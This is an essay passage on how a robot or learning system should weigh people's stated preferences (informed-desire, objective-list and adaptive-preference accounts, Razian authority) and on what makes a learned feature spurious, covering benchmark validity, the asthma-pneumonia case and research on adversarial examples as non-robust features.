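The economist John Harsanyi wanted to count only a person's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. His essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), distinguishes these from manifest preferences, which show in what people do and may rest on false beliefs or careless reasoning. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, which a lack of information does not obviously explain.

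This handles the crack in the mug well, since she would add it to her list as soon as someone showed it to her.

It is harder to say how a person's better-informed self bears on her actual one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article describes a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. Someone has to turn on the light to judge its color, but the chameleon then turns green, so the judgment is sound but no longer about a red chameleon. Informing a person can similarly change what she wants. A woman who knew everything would not want to look up how to clean a keyboard, though her actual self has good reason to.

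Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by asking what the informed person would want her uninformed self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, so milk would make him feel worse and water would help. *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016), a series of blog posts, stresses that this is true whatever Lonnie believes or wants. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water. Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a collection of Railton's essays, adds that what the informed self would want depends on the actual person's dispositions. The account therefore doesn't impose anyone else's good on Lonnie.

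Since Lonnie presumably wants to feel better, the simple account can explain his mistake too. The two accounts differ when experience would change what someone wants for its own sake. For example, a user might tell the robot that the noise of its motors is irrelevant, then spend a week with a silent arm and refuse to go back. On Railton's account, the noise could have mattered to her all along, while on the simple account it began to matter only during that week.

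David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), doubts that anyone could be informed enough to play this role. Knowing what a life is like may require living it, and living some lives rules out experiencing others. Someone who has lived many lives, for example, cannot know how a sheltered life feels to a person who has never known anything else. An adviser with so much experience might also see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and think that self would be better off dead.

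Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) asks why the actual woman should listen to this adviser. Enough information might change her into someone whose concerns the actual woman doesn't recognize as her own. Zhuang's "An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value" (2025) argues that, for things that are good in themselves, the account either has trouble explaining why they should guide her or becomes circular.

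None of this has much force for a crack in a mug, since she needs to learn only one fact and will still be the same person afterwards. It has more force when a feature concerns how she wants to live, such as whether she would rather fetch the coffee herself. Either way, the informed account treats "height is irrelevant" as something like a prediction that she would still say so if she knew more. The robot can sometimes test this prediction by telling her more. When it can't, someone has to guess what she would say, which is what Gabriel means by applying a corrective filter to observed preferences.

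### Things that matter whatever anyone wants

Some philosophers think that even a fully informed person can be wrong about her own good. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes the Objective List Theory, on which certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things typically include knowledge and the development of one's abilities. Gabriel discusses a practical version in which an AI system promotes goods such as health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. He thinks people disagree less about these than about which goals it is rational to have.

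A stock example, which Gabriel also mentions, is someone who devotes their life to counting the blades of grass in a field and neglects their health and relationships. This person could be fully informed, so if we think something has gone wrong, we have to say the goal isn't worth the sacrifice.

In the kitchen, the woman might tell the robot not to bother keeping hot coffee away from her face. She knows exactly how hot it is and doesn't care. If physical safety is on the list, the distance between the mug and her face matters, and she is wrong to think it doesn't, even if no further fact would change her mind.

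In "Facts and Values", another 1986 essay, Railton objected that something can't be part of a person's good if it wouldn't appeal to her at all even if she were rational and aware. This seems to me the best objection to including knowledge or beauty on a list of goods, but a weaker objection to including the avoidance of burns.

A list of what is good for a person is also too coarse to cover most features of a kitchen. It may include safety, but it won't settle whether the mug should pass to the left or the right of the vase. And even if a person is wrong about her own good, it doesn't follow that a robot may overrule her.

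### Responses under suitable conditions

Mark Johnston, who coined the term "response-dependence", applied it to properties that are dispositions to produce a certain response in certain people under certain conditions. Philip Pettit made a weaker claim about concepts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that our concept of red picks out whichever property looks red to normal observers in normal circumstances, and that what this property is remains an open question.

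A robot arm moves in an unsettling way only if some movement of it would unsettle someone. An engineer could find out what causes that response, which might be jerkiness or a lack of warning. On this account, people's responses have an authority that their predictions of those responses lack. If someone says from the sofa that the arm's speed is irrelevant, but then steps back each time it swings past, her response shows that she was wrong.

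It is hard to say which conditions are suitable for judging. For color, Wright can specify the light outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Nobody has an equivalent for robot arms. A person may find the arm alarming on their first day with it and restful on their hundredth, and it isn't obvious which day's judgment should count.

We could require her to respond reasonably, but Wright's discussion of morality shows a problem with this. To judge well whether a remark was culpably insensitive, in his example, someone has to know the facts, pay attention and have suitable moral principles, and whether their principles are suitable is itself a moral question. The conditions therefore presuppose the sort of fact that the judgments were supposed to settle. Similarly, we can't say which reactions to the arm are reasonable without some view of what is worth being alarmed by.

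### Wants that have shrunk to fit

Imagine the woman uses a wheelchair and has lived for years with cupboards she can't reach. She tells the robot that the top shelf is irrelevant. Perhaps nothing up there interests her, or perhaps she stopped wanting what was there because she couldn't have it.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls wants of the latter kind adaptive preferences, after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster objects to them because a process the person doesn't notice or control brings her wants into line with her options. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to live with a limit, which he thinks can be sensible. His test therefore depends on how the want formed, and she would say the same thing about the shelf either way.

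Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), discusses women in a region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government program reached them, they apparently didn't regard their conditions as unhealthy or unjust. If asked what mattered to them, they might not have mentioned clean water. Nussbaum compares such preferences with a list of central human capabilities, including bodily health, so she can call them distorted without knowing how they formed.

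This brings back the worry about who writes the list, and here the outsider is usually richer and more powerful than the person whose preferences are being judged. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) tries to keep the idea that bad conditions can distort preferences while limiting what outsiders may do about it. Khader treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably be given up under better ones. Khader warns that much of what looks like adaptation is sensible bargaining by people with few options, and recommends that outsiders talk with them before concluding anything.

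Under the simple account, an adaptive preference is not an error, because the person really has it. More information may not remove it either, since the woman in the wheelchair already knows that the shelf is there. Khader's approach suggests that the robot should fetch a few things down and see whether she begins to ask for them. If she doesn't, that is some evidence that she meant what she said. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists adaptive preferences among the reasons that giving users what their clicks suggest they want is not enough, but a system that has only clicks cannot run this kind of test.

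### Whose judgment counts?

The table could also be in a shared office, where the user says it doesn't matter how close the mug passes to her colleague's chair, and the colleague says it does. The technician wants to limit the tilt to ten degrees. The manufacturer has capped the arm's speed, and nobody in the office can change the cap.

She should probably defer to the technician about tilt, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers an explanation of why. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz returns to his "service conception", which concerns when one person could be justified in submitting to another's will. His main answer, the normal justification thesis, is that submitting is normally justified when someone would comply better with reasons they already have by following the other person's directives than by following their own judgment. She already has a reason to keep her laptop dry,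 and the technician knows more about spills.

Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes a passage in which Raz adds that a directive replaces the reasons it depends on. If the technician allowed for full mugs when setting the limit, she shouldn't weigh the limit against her own impression that the mug looks full, because that would count the same reason twice. The limit binds her even when it is a degree too strict, so for Raz, someone can have authority to decide and still be mistaken.

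But Raz's thesis supports the authority of whoever best serves her reasons, and that may not be her. A robot that predicted her satisfaction better than she could would seem to acquire authority over her. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that helping someone comply better with her reasons is the wrong kind of reason for having authority over her. She might do well to follow the technician's advice, but that doesn't give him the standing to demand that she follow it.

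Raz limits the thesis to matters where getting things right is more important than deciding for oneself. This limit is a better reason to leave the choice of mug to her than any claim about her accuracy. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani writes that Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and finds this condition problematic. The condition would certainly be hard to meet for a robot whose learned representation nobody can read.

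Her right to decide doesn't cover what happens at the colleague's chair. Even if her judgment fully settles what she wants, it doesn't settle whether he minds hot coffee passing his ear. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator. That focus makes it easy to overlook the colleague.

Sometimes the user and the colleague will disagree even though neither has missed a fact. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, points out that if two photographs of the same scene conflict, a camera must have been faulty or misused. He doubts that every moral disagreement, such as one over the status of animals, involves a fault of that sort, though one side may still be morally at fault. How much noise and risk people in an office should put up with for a colleague's coffee looks like a similar question. More data on spills would narrow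 the disagreement but might not end it.

Gabriel concludes that the central task is to find principles people can accept as fair despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true ones. On this view, nobody gains authority by being the best judge. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* similarly argues that Raz's normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. People who lose an office vote about the robot might have to accept the result even if they know more about coffee than the winners.

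Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this kind of thinking to AI systems in general. They propose that a system follow standards that suit its social role and that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on, rather than match one person's preferences or add up everybody's. They think learning a reward function from people suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Carrying coffee in a private kitchen may well be such a task. In the office, the standards for a coffee robot might include a minimum distance from anyone's face, whatever the user wants.

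The proposal explains why the user can't just delete that feature, but part of the difficulty is now deciding what "relevant" means. The manufacturer set the speed cap before anyone in the office could object. A visitor who sits at the table once a year won't take part in the negotiation either, even though the coffee passes just as close to her.

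## What makes a feature spurious, and does the answer depend on people?

If a robot steers around a blue mat because the laptop has always stood on it, most engineers would call the mat a spurious feature. They might say that the mat has nothing to do with keeping the laptop dry, that it won't always be under the laptop, that the laptop's owner would never have used it as a cue herself, or that relying on it could ruin her keyboard. All of these reasons count against the mat, but in other cases they conflict.

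Statisticians have a simpler definition. They call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, meaning that it arose by chance or because a third factor causes both variables. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Both depend on the phase of the moon, and changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious. Someone who measured the light at night could still predict the tides fairly well, and a researcher who only wants good predictions may not object to using the correlation.

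### Four reasons for the same word

To find out what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious", Bell and Wang searched a database of publications for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available PDF. They then took a random sample of 200 and removed low-quality preprints and papers on other subjects, such as "shortcut connections" in neural networks, which left 49. To these they added 16 frequently cited papers from the bibliographies.

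Both researchers read and coded these 65 papers independently, then compared their readings and agreed on four reasons, which they call pragmatic frames. With a research assistant, they applied these frames to the other 513 papers and found 222 more relevant ones, for a total of 287.

| Why the correlation is spurious | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalize to new data | 126 | 44% |
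| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to 130% because a single paper could give several reasons. The list of reasons came from the first 65 papers, which may have made those reasons easier to find in the rest. Bell and Wang did watch for new ones, and they don't claim the list is complete. The search would also have missed papers that discuss the problem only as "dataset bias". The exact percentages therefore matter less than how rare the causal definition is.

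Each of the four common reasons depends on something that researchers often leave unstated. No correlation holds in every situation, so anyone who objects that a correlation fails to generalize needs to say which situations they mean. For example, a model might work on photographs from another city but fail on photographs from another continent. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify the situations they have in mind.

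Relevance depends on the task. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes a picture of a person posing with a fish they have caught. The picture's only label is "tench", the kind of fish, because the thousand permitted labels include "scuba diver" but not "angler". Only the fish is relevant to someone choosing among those labels, but the person holding it matters at least as much to someone describing the photograph.

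A true and stable correlation can still be harmful. Minority groups attract a lot of abuse online, so comments that mention them are more likely than others to be abusive. A filter that relies on this correlation will also flag harmless comments containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian". In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women, so a model that classifies hair color tends to use gender as a clue. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a protected attribute, but Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to do much harm.

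The result of comparing a model with people may depend on which people are chosen, since some experiments on visual perception give different results in different societies. And if a feature is spurious whenever a human would not use it, then every useful pattern that people cannot perceive is spurious. This is a problem in medicine, where researchers often want a system that outperforms doctors.

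Bell and Wang conclude from a survey of papers that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder". The survey supports a weaker claim, that researchers use the word in different ways and often leave out what would make it precise. It can't rule out that there is a fact about whether a correlation will still hold next year.

### Formal definitions

Several researchers have tried to define spuriousness mathematically. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the informal idea that a model depends on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Call that thing Z, and let X(z) be the input the model would have received if Z had been z. The model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

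f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

In their example, a model predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, so the model isn't invariant to sentiment. This may be a fault, because perhaps book reviewers are more cheerful than clothing reviewers and readers of book reviews are also more generous with their votes. But an enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review, which really would be more helpful.

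The equation doesn't determine which of these links the model should ignore, because the analyst has to choose Z before applying it. Veitch and colleagues call this a "problem-specific judgement". *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise describes invariance tests as changing a property that an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant.

To be invariant to sentiment, a model has to ignore everything in the text that sentiment influences, including how detailed the review is. Veitch and colleagues prove that this can mean discarding information that would be useful in every setting.

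The analyst also has to know whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, because the two cases need different corrections during training. Readers vote on a review after reading it, so the text causes the votes, and the model's predictions should be unrelated to sentiment overall. Reviewers write the text to explain their star rating, so the rating causes the text, and the predictions should be unrelated to Z among reviews with the same rating.

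In one test, the researchers attached a meaningless tag to the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the tag correlated with the rating. They then switched the tags and counted how often the predicted rating changed. The right correction reduced this to 1.4% of reviews, while the wrong one reduced it to 2.8% at best and badly damaged accuracy. The method relies on an analyst to specify the direction of causation, but an analyst who reverses it has made a factual mistake.

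In 2021, Gardner and colleagues proposed a definition that needs no causal arrows. They argued that in tasks that require understanding language, any correlation between a single word and the right answer is spurious, because context can always reverse a word's meaning. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) tests this idea on simple restaurant reviews. Suppose 40 out of 100 reviews praise pizza, 10 criticize pizza, 10 praise sushi and 40 criticize sushi. Then 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are favorable, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review just as favorable.

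Now suppose that the reviews consist of four phrases, all equally common: "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Half of the reviews containing "delicious" are favorable and half are not, so the word predicts nothing by itself. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" always reverses the verdict. A word can therefore affect the answer without predicting it, and the reverse is also possible.

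In real text, almost every word correlates somewhat with the answer, so counting correlations can't identify the ones that will cause trouble. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. Even a causal definition doesn't explain why researchers are more suspicious of "not" than of "delicious", since changing either can reverse the meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many supposedly spurious features of language are like "not" in this way, and that models shouldn't be made invariant to them. A model should use "not" together with the rest of the sentence, because a model that ignored it would misread "the pizza was not good".

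Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, define a feature as non-spurious to the extent that adding it is enough to produce the label. For a feature Z and a label Y that are each either 0 or 1, they measure this by the probability of sufficiency:

PS = P(Y(Z = 1) = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0)

If we add a dog's face to photographs without dogs, the label will nearly always change to "dog", so the face is non-spurious. Adding grass will hardly ever change the label, so grass is spurious, however often dogs and grass appear together in unedited photographs.

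In this part of their work, Wang and Jordan assume that the labels come from annotators who look only at the image, so a cause of the label is a cause of what the annotators say. Suppose an annotator labels photographs of mugs as safe or unsafe. If we add a crack too fine for her to notice, her label doesn't change, so the crack's probability of sufficiency (PS) is zero and it counts as spurious. If the labels came from filling each mug and checking for leaks, the same crack could have a high PS. The formula is the same in both cases, so whether the crack counts as spurious depends on which source of labels someone chose.

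### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one system learned the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

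The pattern was real because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below the average. The doctors on the project also suspected that people with asthma notice breathing problems earlier and seek help sooner, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a conference talk.

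About 11% of the patients in one of the project's datasets died. As an invented example, suppose 6% of asthmatic patients die when they receive intensive care and 25% would die without it. A model trained on the records of patients who received that care would learn the 6% rate, class asthmatic patients as low-risk and recommend sending them home, where 25% would die.

This pattern generalizes by the usual test. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that models that use it score better on patients whose records they have not seen. The pattern would presumably also hold in any other hospital that treats asthmatic patients the same way. But it would break down once a hospital acted on the predictions, because asthmatic patients would no longer get the care that had kept them alive.

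Relevance doesn't help much, since asthma is plainly relevant to pneumonia. The model's mistake is to treat asthma as lowering the patient's risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing asthma from the model, but an asthmatic patient would then get the same risk score as a similar patient without asthma, which is still too low for someone who might be sent home. They also suggest having an expert change the score so that asthma raises the predicted risk, which seems better to me.

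A doctor would use asthma too, but as a reason to admit the patient. Comparing the model with a doctor gives the right answer here, because doctors know why these patients survived. But when Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on data from the same project, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had recognized in the original study. They suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains these patterns as well.

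The model could clearly harm patients if a hospital used it to decide whom to admit. But Caruana considers the same model, unrepaired, good for health insurers. An insurer estimating how many asthmatic patients will die under the usual care should expect a low number.

The pattern isn't clearly spurious by the statisticians' definition either. Asthma gets patients into intensive care, which lowers their risk of death, so asthma does help to cause the low death rate. To see the danger, we have to ask how asthma would affect the risk of death if everyone got the same treatment. That question matters because the hospital intends to change who gets treated.

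The insurer can answer its question from the records. The hospital needs to know how many asthmatic patients would die without intensive care, and Caruana (2017) notes that collecting the right data on asthma would be unethical. Neither answer depends on anyone's opinion, but people decide which question to build the model for.

This case also shows why the team was wary of models it couldn't interpret. Neural networks were the most accurate, and the researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in them. They still decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't know which other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

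### Why benchmarks disagree

Researchers have developed many methods to stop models from relying on spurious correlations, and they compare these methods on benchmarks, which are standard datasets with a scoring rule. In the Waterbirds benchmark, for example, a model has to distinguish water birds from land birds, and the background counts as irrelevant. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst, such as water birds pictured on land.

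*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) looked at published results for 22 methods and found that the benchmarks often rank them differently. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another collection of images. Across all the methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

The researchers propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others, or there is no problem to fix. Different methods should get different scores. Finally, a benchmark should agree most closely with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they trained the same kind of model in the ordinary way and again with more weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from relying on the correlation. They then calculated

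K = log [P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ordinary model)]

where the labels are the correct ones for the worst group. A high K means that the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task difficult. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, but −0.47 for NICO++, where the reweighted model did worse than the ordinary one. NICO++ seems to be difficult mainly for other reasons, which would help to explain why it ranks the methods so differently.

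One benchmark, ImageNetBG, met none of the requirements. MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can tell how two sentences are related, did not agree with similar benchmarks. That result is less certain because K depends on the type of model, and most of the other benchmarks use images. Bell and colleagues say that K values from language models and image models are not comparable.

Bell and colleagues recommend choosing the method that does best on the valid benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. They compared this approach with two simpler strategies on eight datasets. It gave the best result on five, counting one tie, but never beat the better of the simpler strategies by much more than one percentage point. On MetaShift, it did almost eight points worse than the better of them. The advice seems sensible, but the evidence for it is still limited.

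When two benchmarks disagree, a good score on one is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. The disagreement doesn't show that spuriousness is a matter of taste, since the benchmarks may be measuring different things or measuring the same thing badly. But the benchmarks do depend on people, because someone has to choose the attribute that defines the groups, such as the background of a photograph or the gender of a celebrity, before anyone can calculate a worst-group score or K. A correlation that nobody thought to label won't show up in the results.

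A benchmark can also be valid and still be a bad choice for reasons that K doesn't measure. CelebA meets all three requirements, but Bell and colleagues say that researchers should stop using it, because its binary gender labels reinforce views that could harm people who don't fit them.

### What people settle and what the world settles

People decide what a system is for, so a hospital and an insurer can both be right when their systems handle asthma differently. People also choose the situations in which the system has to work, the harms that rule out a feature even if it predicts well, and how much accuracy they would give up to avoid those harms. Once they have made these choices, it is a matter of fact whether a correlation holds in those situations and what happens when someone acts on it.

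The formal definitions can obscure this division because they require people to supply both the goals and the causal assumptions. But people have a different kind of authority over each. An analyst who draws a causal arrow is making a claim about how the data came about, so the analyst's judgment is only evidence for that claim, and an experiment can prove it wrong. The same is true of crowd workers who label features as spurious, unless the system's task is to predict what those workers would say.

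The woman can decide that the arm should avoid her laptop wherever she puts it. The blue mat is then a bad guide to the laptop's location, because she can move the laptop without it. If someone had bolted the laptop to the mat, the mat would be a good guide, even if that seemed strange to her. She might also sincerely tell the robot that she never moves the laptop, then carry it to the other end of the table when the sun shines on the screen.

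## Can a feature matter when no person would have picked it?

The laptop's owner can see the blue mat, even if she would never have used it as a cue. Image classifiers also rely on patterns that people can't see, and some of these patterns help them label new photographs correctly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by training networks on photographs that nearly all seemed mislabeled.

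Ilyas and colleagues wanted to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a model get them wrong. In one well-known case, a network recognized a panda, then labelled the same photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small to see. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that such changes often affect something that helps distinguish the classes, whereas earlier researchers had tended to treat the errors as flaws in the network or accidents of its training data.

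Suppose a label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a feature f gives each photograph x a number. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature useful if, for some ρ above zero,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over photographs. The feature is also robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

In an invented example, two features are both 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. One measures snout length, and the permitted changes can shift it by only 0.1, so a dog still scores at least 0.9. The other measures a faint texture, and the same changes can shift it by 2, which gives a dog the score of a cat. The texture is a useful but non-robust feature because it predicts perfectly in unaltered photographs but can fail under these changes. The snout predicts no better in unaltered photographs, so nothing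 in ordinary training favors it over the texture.

### Learning from the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues began with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph that still clearly showed a cat might now be labeled "deer". They then trained a second network on only the altered photographs and tested it on unaltered ones.

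In one version they picked the new class at random. In another they followed a fixed rule that relabeled every cat as a deer and every dog as a frog. They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
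| Altered, new class picked by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get about 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs right. The last row is the best evidence, even though its scores are the lowest. A network that had learned from the visible animals would have labelled cats in the test as deer and got almost everything wrong. This network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the alterations, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs of deer.

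The researchers also did the reverse, starting with a network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training) and building photographs that contained mainly the features it used. An ordinary network trained on these photographs was much harder to fool. Removing features from the data therefore gave some of the same protection as adversarial training.

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon". A tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well. An adversarial example looks absurd to us because the photograph has barely changed by human standards of similarity. In a simplified mathematical case, they prove that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the measure of distance that follows from the data and the one that limits the attacker. They conclude that making a model robust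 and interpretable requires building human assumptions into its training.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a model that ignored every feature people would not use would sometimes lose accuracy on new photographs.

### Replies and later evidence

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) argued that the alterations might also slightly strengthen visible features, which a network could then learn from. Goh estimated that this could explain at least 23.5% accuracy, out of 88%, when the new classes were random. This effect can't explain the results under the fixed rule, because there the visible features point to the wrong class.

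Eric Wallace suggested in another reply that the second network was just learning what the first had learned, since the first network determined the alterations. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) more or less agree in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but point out that the second network would have done badly on ordinary photographs if it had learned only useless patterns.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to make adversarial examples with no useful features. The method alters a photograph so that one network misclassifies it but ten others, trained on the same data from different starting points, do not. These alterations fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method under one common limit on changes. When Nakkiran used them to repeat the experiment on wrong labels, the new network classified 2.5%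 of ordinary photographs correctly and gave 75.9% of them the wrong class that the fixed rule predicted.

Some adversarial examples are faults of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that fixing such faults won't remove the vulnerability that comes from useful features.

Nakkiran's figures also give some reason for caution about how strongly networks prefer the hidden patterns. Even with the standard alterations, the new network followed the visible animal more often than the hidden pattern, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Under a different limit on the changes, it followed the hidden pattern more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%.

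The hidden patterns may also be partly familiar to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things we recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a person might well have picked the feature, but at a scale where a tiny change can't alter it.

A more serious objection is that non-robust features may be useful only to networks that learn in one way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three other kinds of training that don't use labels. In one, the network learns to match altered copies of the same photograph. In another it learns to fill in missing patches, and in the third it learns to remove noise. They trained networks on photographs containing only robust or only non-robust features, then measured how accurately a simple classifier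 could use what each network had learned. They divided this accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary photographs and recorded the worst result across all four kinds of training.

On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of photographs, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of learning than real features of the images. Both sets of features came from networks trained with labels, which might have put them at a disadvantage in other ways of learning, but the robust ones still carried over well. The study also casts doubt on the robust features, because networks that learned from them in other ways were easy to fool.

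Later research has tried to explain where the vulnerability comes from. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove that on a certain kind of structured data, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature, while adversarial training strengthens the robust one. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look at how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because only a few features are active at once. But suppose a "gibbon" feature overlaps slightly with fifty others and picks up a tenth of each one's activity. An attacker can then add 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to "gibbon" by raising each of the fifty by only 0.2.

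Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition made the networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could test only the second effect in a real image classifier, and only with an indirect measure, so they don't claim that superposition is the only reason networks can be fooled.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi gave a similar artificial network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, and treated the faint ones as non-robust. Under adversarial training, the network dropped exactly those 70. However, the strong features were 30 times larger, so errors on them could count 900 times as much in the squared error. The result is therefore not very surprising, and it may differ for photographs.

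Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measure how often each explanation applies. They train four more copies of a network from different starting points and check whether an alteration changes the copies' answers too. If it does, it has probably affected features that all the networks share. Otherwise, it has probably exploited a fault in one of them. Small alterations often exploit faults, while larger ones mostly affect shared features. The method assumes that the copies learn the same features, but Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true for every kind of network.

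Crawford and colleagues describe the theory of non-robust features as widely accepted but incomplete, while Gorton and Lewis say there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism. Other groups have replicated the experiment on wrong labels. Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem the theory explains, and whether a pattern that helps only one kind of learner counts as a feature of the world.

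### Green, grue and lens flares

That last disagreement resembles a much older one, raised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, about why we expect emeralds to stay green. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements predict different colors after t.

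Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. He defined "bleen" as blue before t or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before t or bleen after it, and complain that our word is the one that mentions a time. More emeralds won't help, since each new one fits both statements until t arrives. Goodman concluded that we project "green" onto future cases because it is entrenched in our practices, and that entrenchment could be an accident of history.

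The blue mat is an easier problem than grue. Anyone who suspects that the robot relies on the mat can move the laptop and see what happens, but no experiment before t can separate green from grue. Nakkiran makes a similar complaint about the definition of non-robust features. He argues that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so we learn little about the data from the definition.

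W. V. Quine tried to give a better reason for preferring green. Evolution shaped our sense of which things are similar, because ancestors who noticed useful similarities were more likely to survive. That gives us some reason to trust the features that seem natural to us, but it doesn't show that other features are useless. Quine expected mature sciences to rely less on our untrained sense of similarity.

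In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that neural networks may offer science a different starting point, because they aren't limited to the features that evolution made obvious to us. Many birds, for example, have a fourth type of color receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most people can't. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might fail to understand how the birds choose mates.

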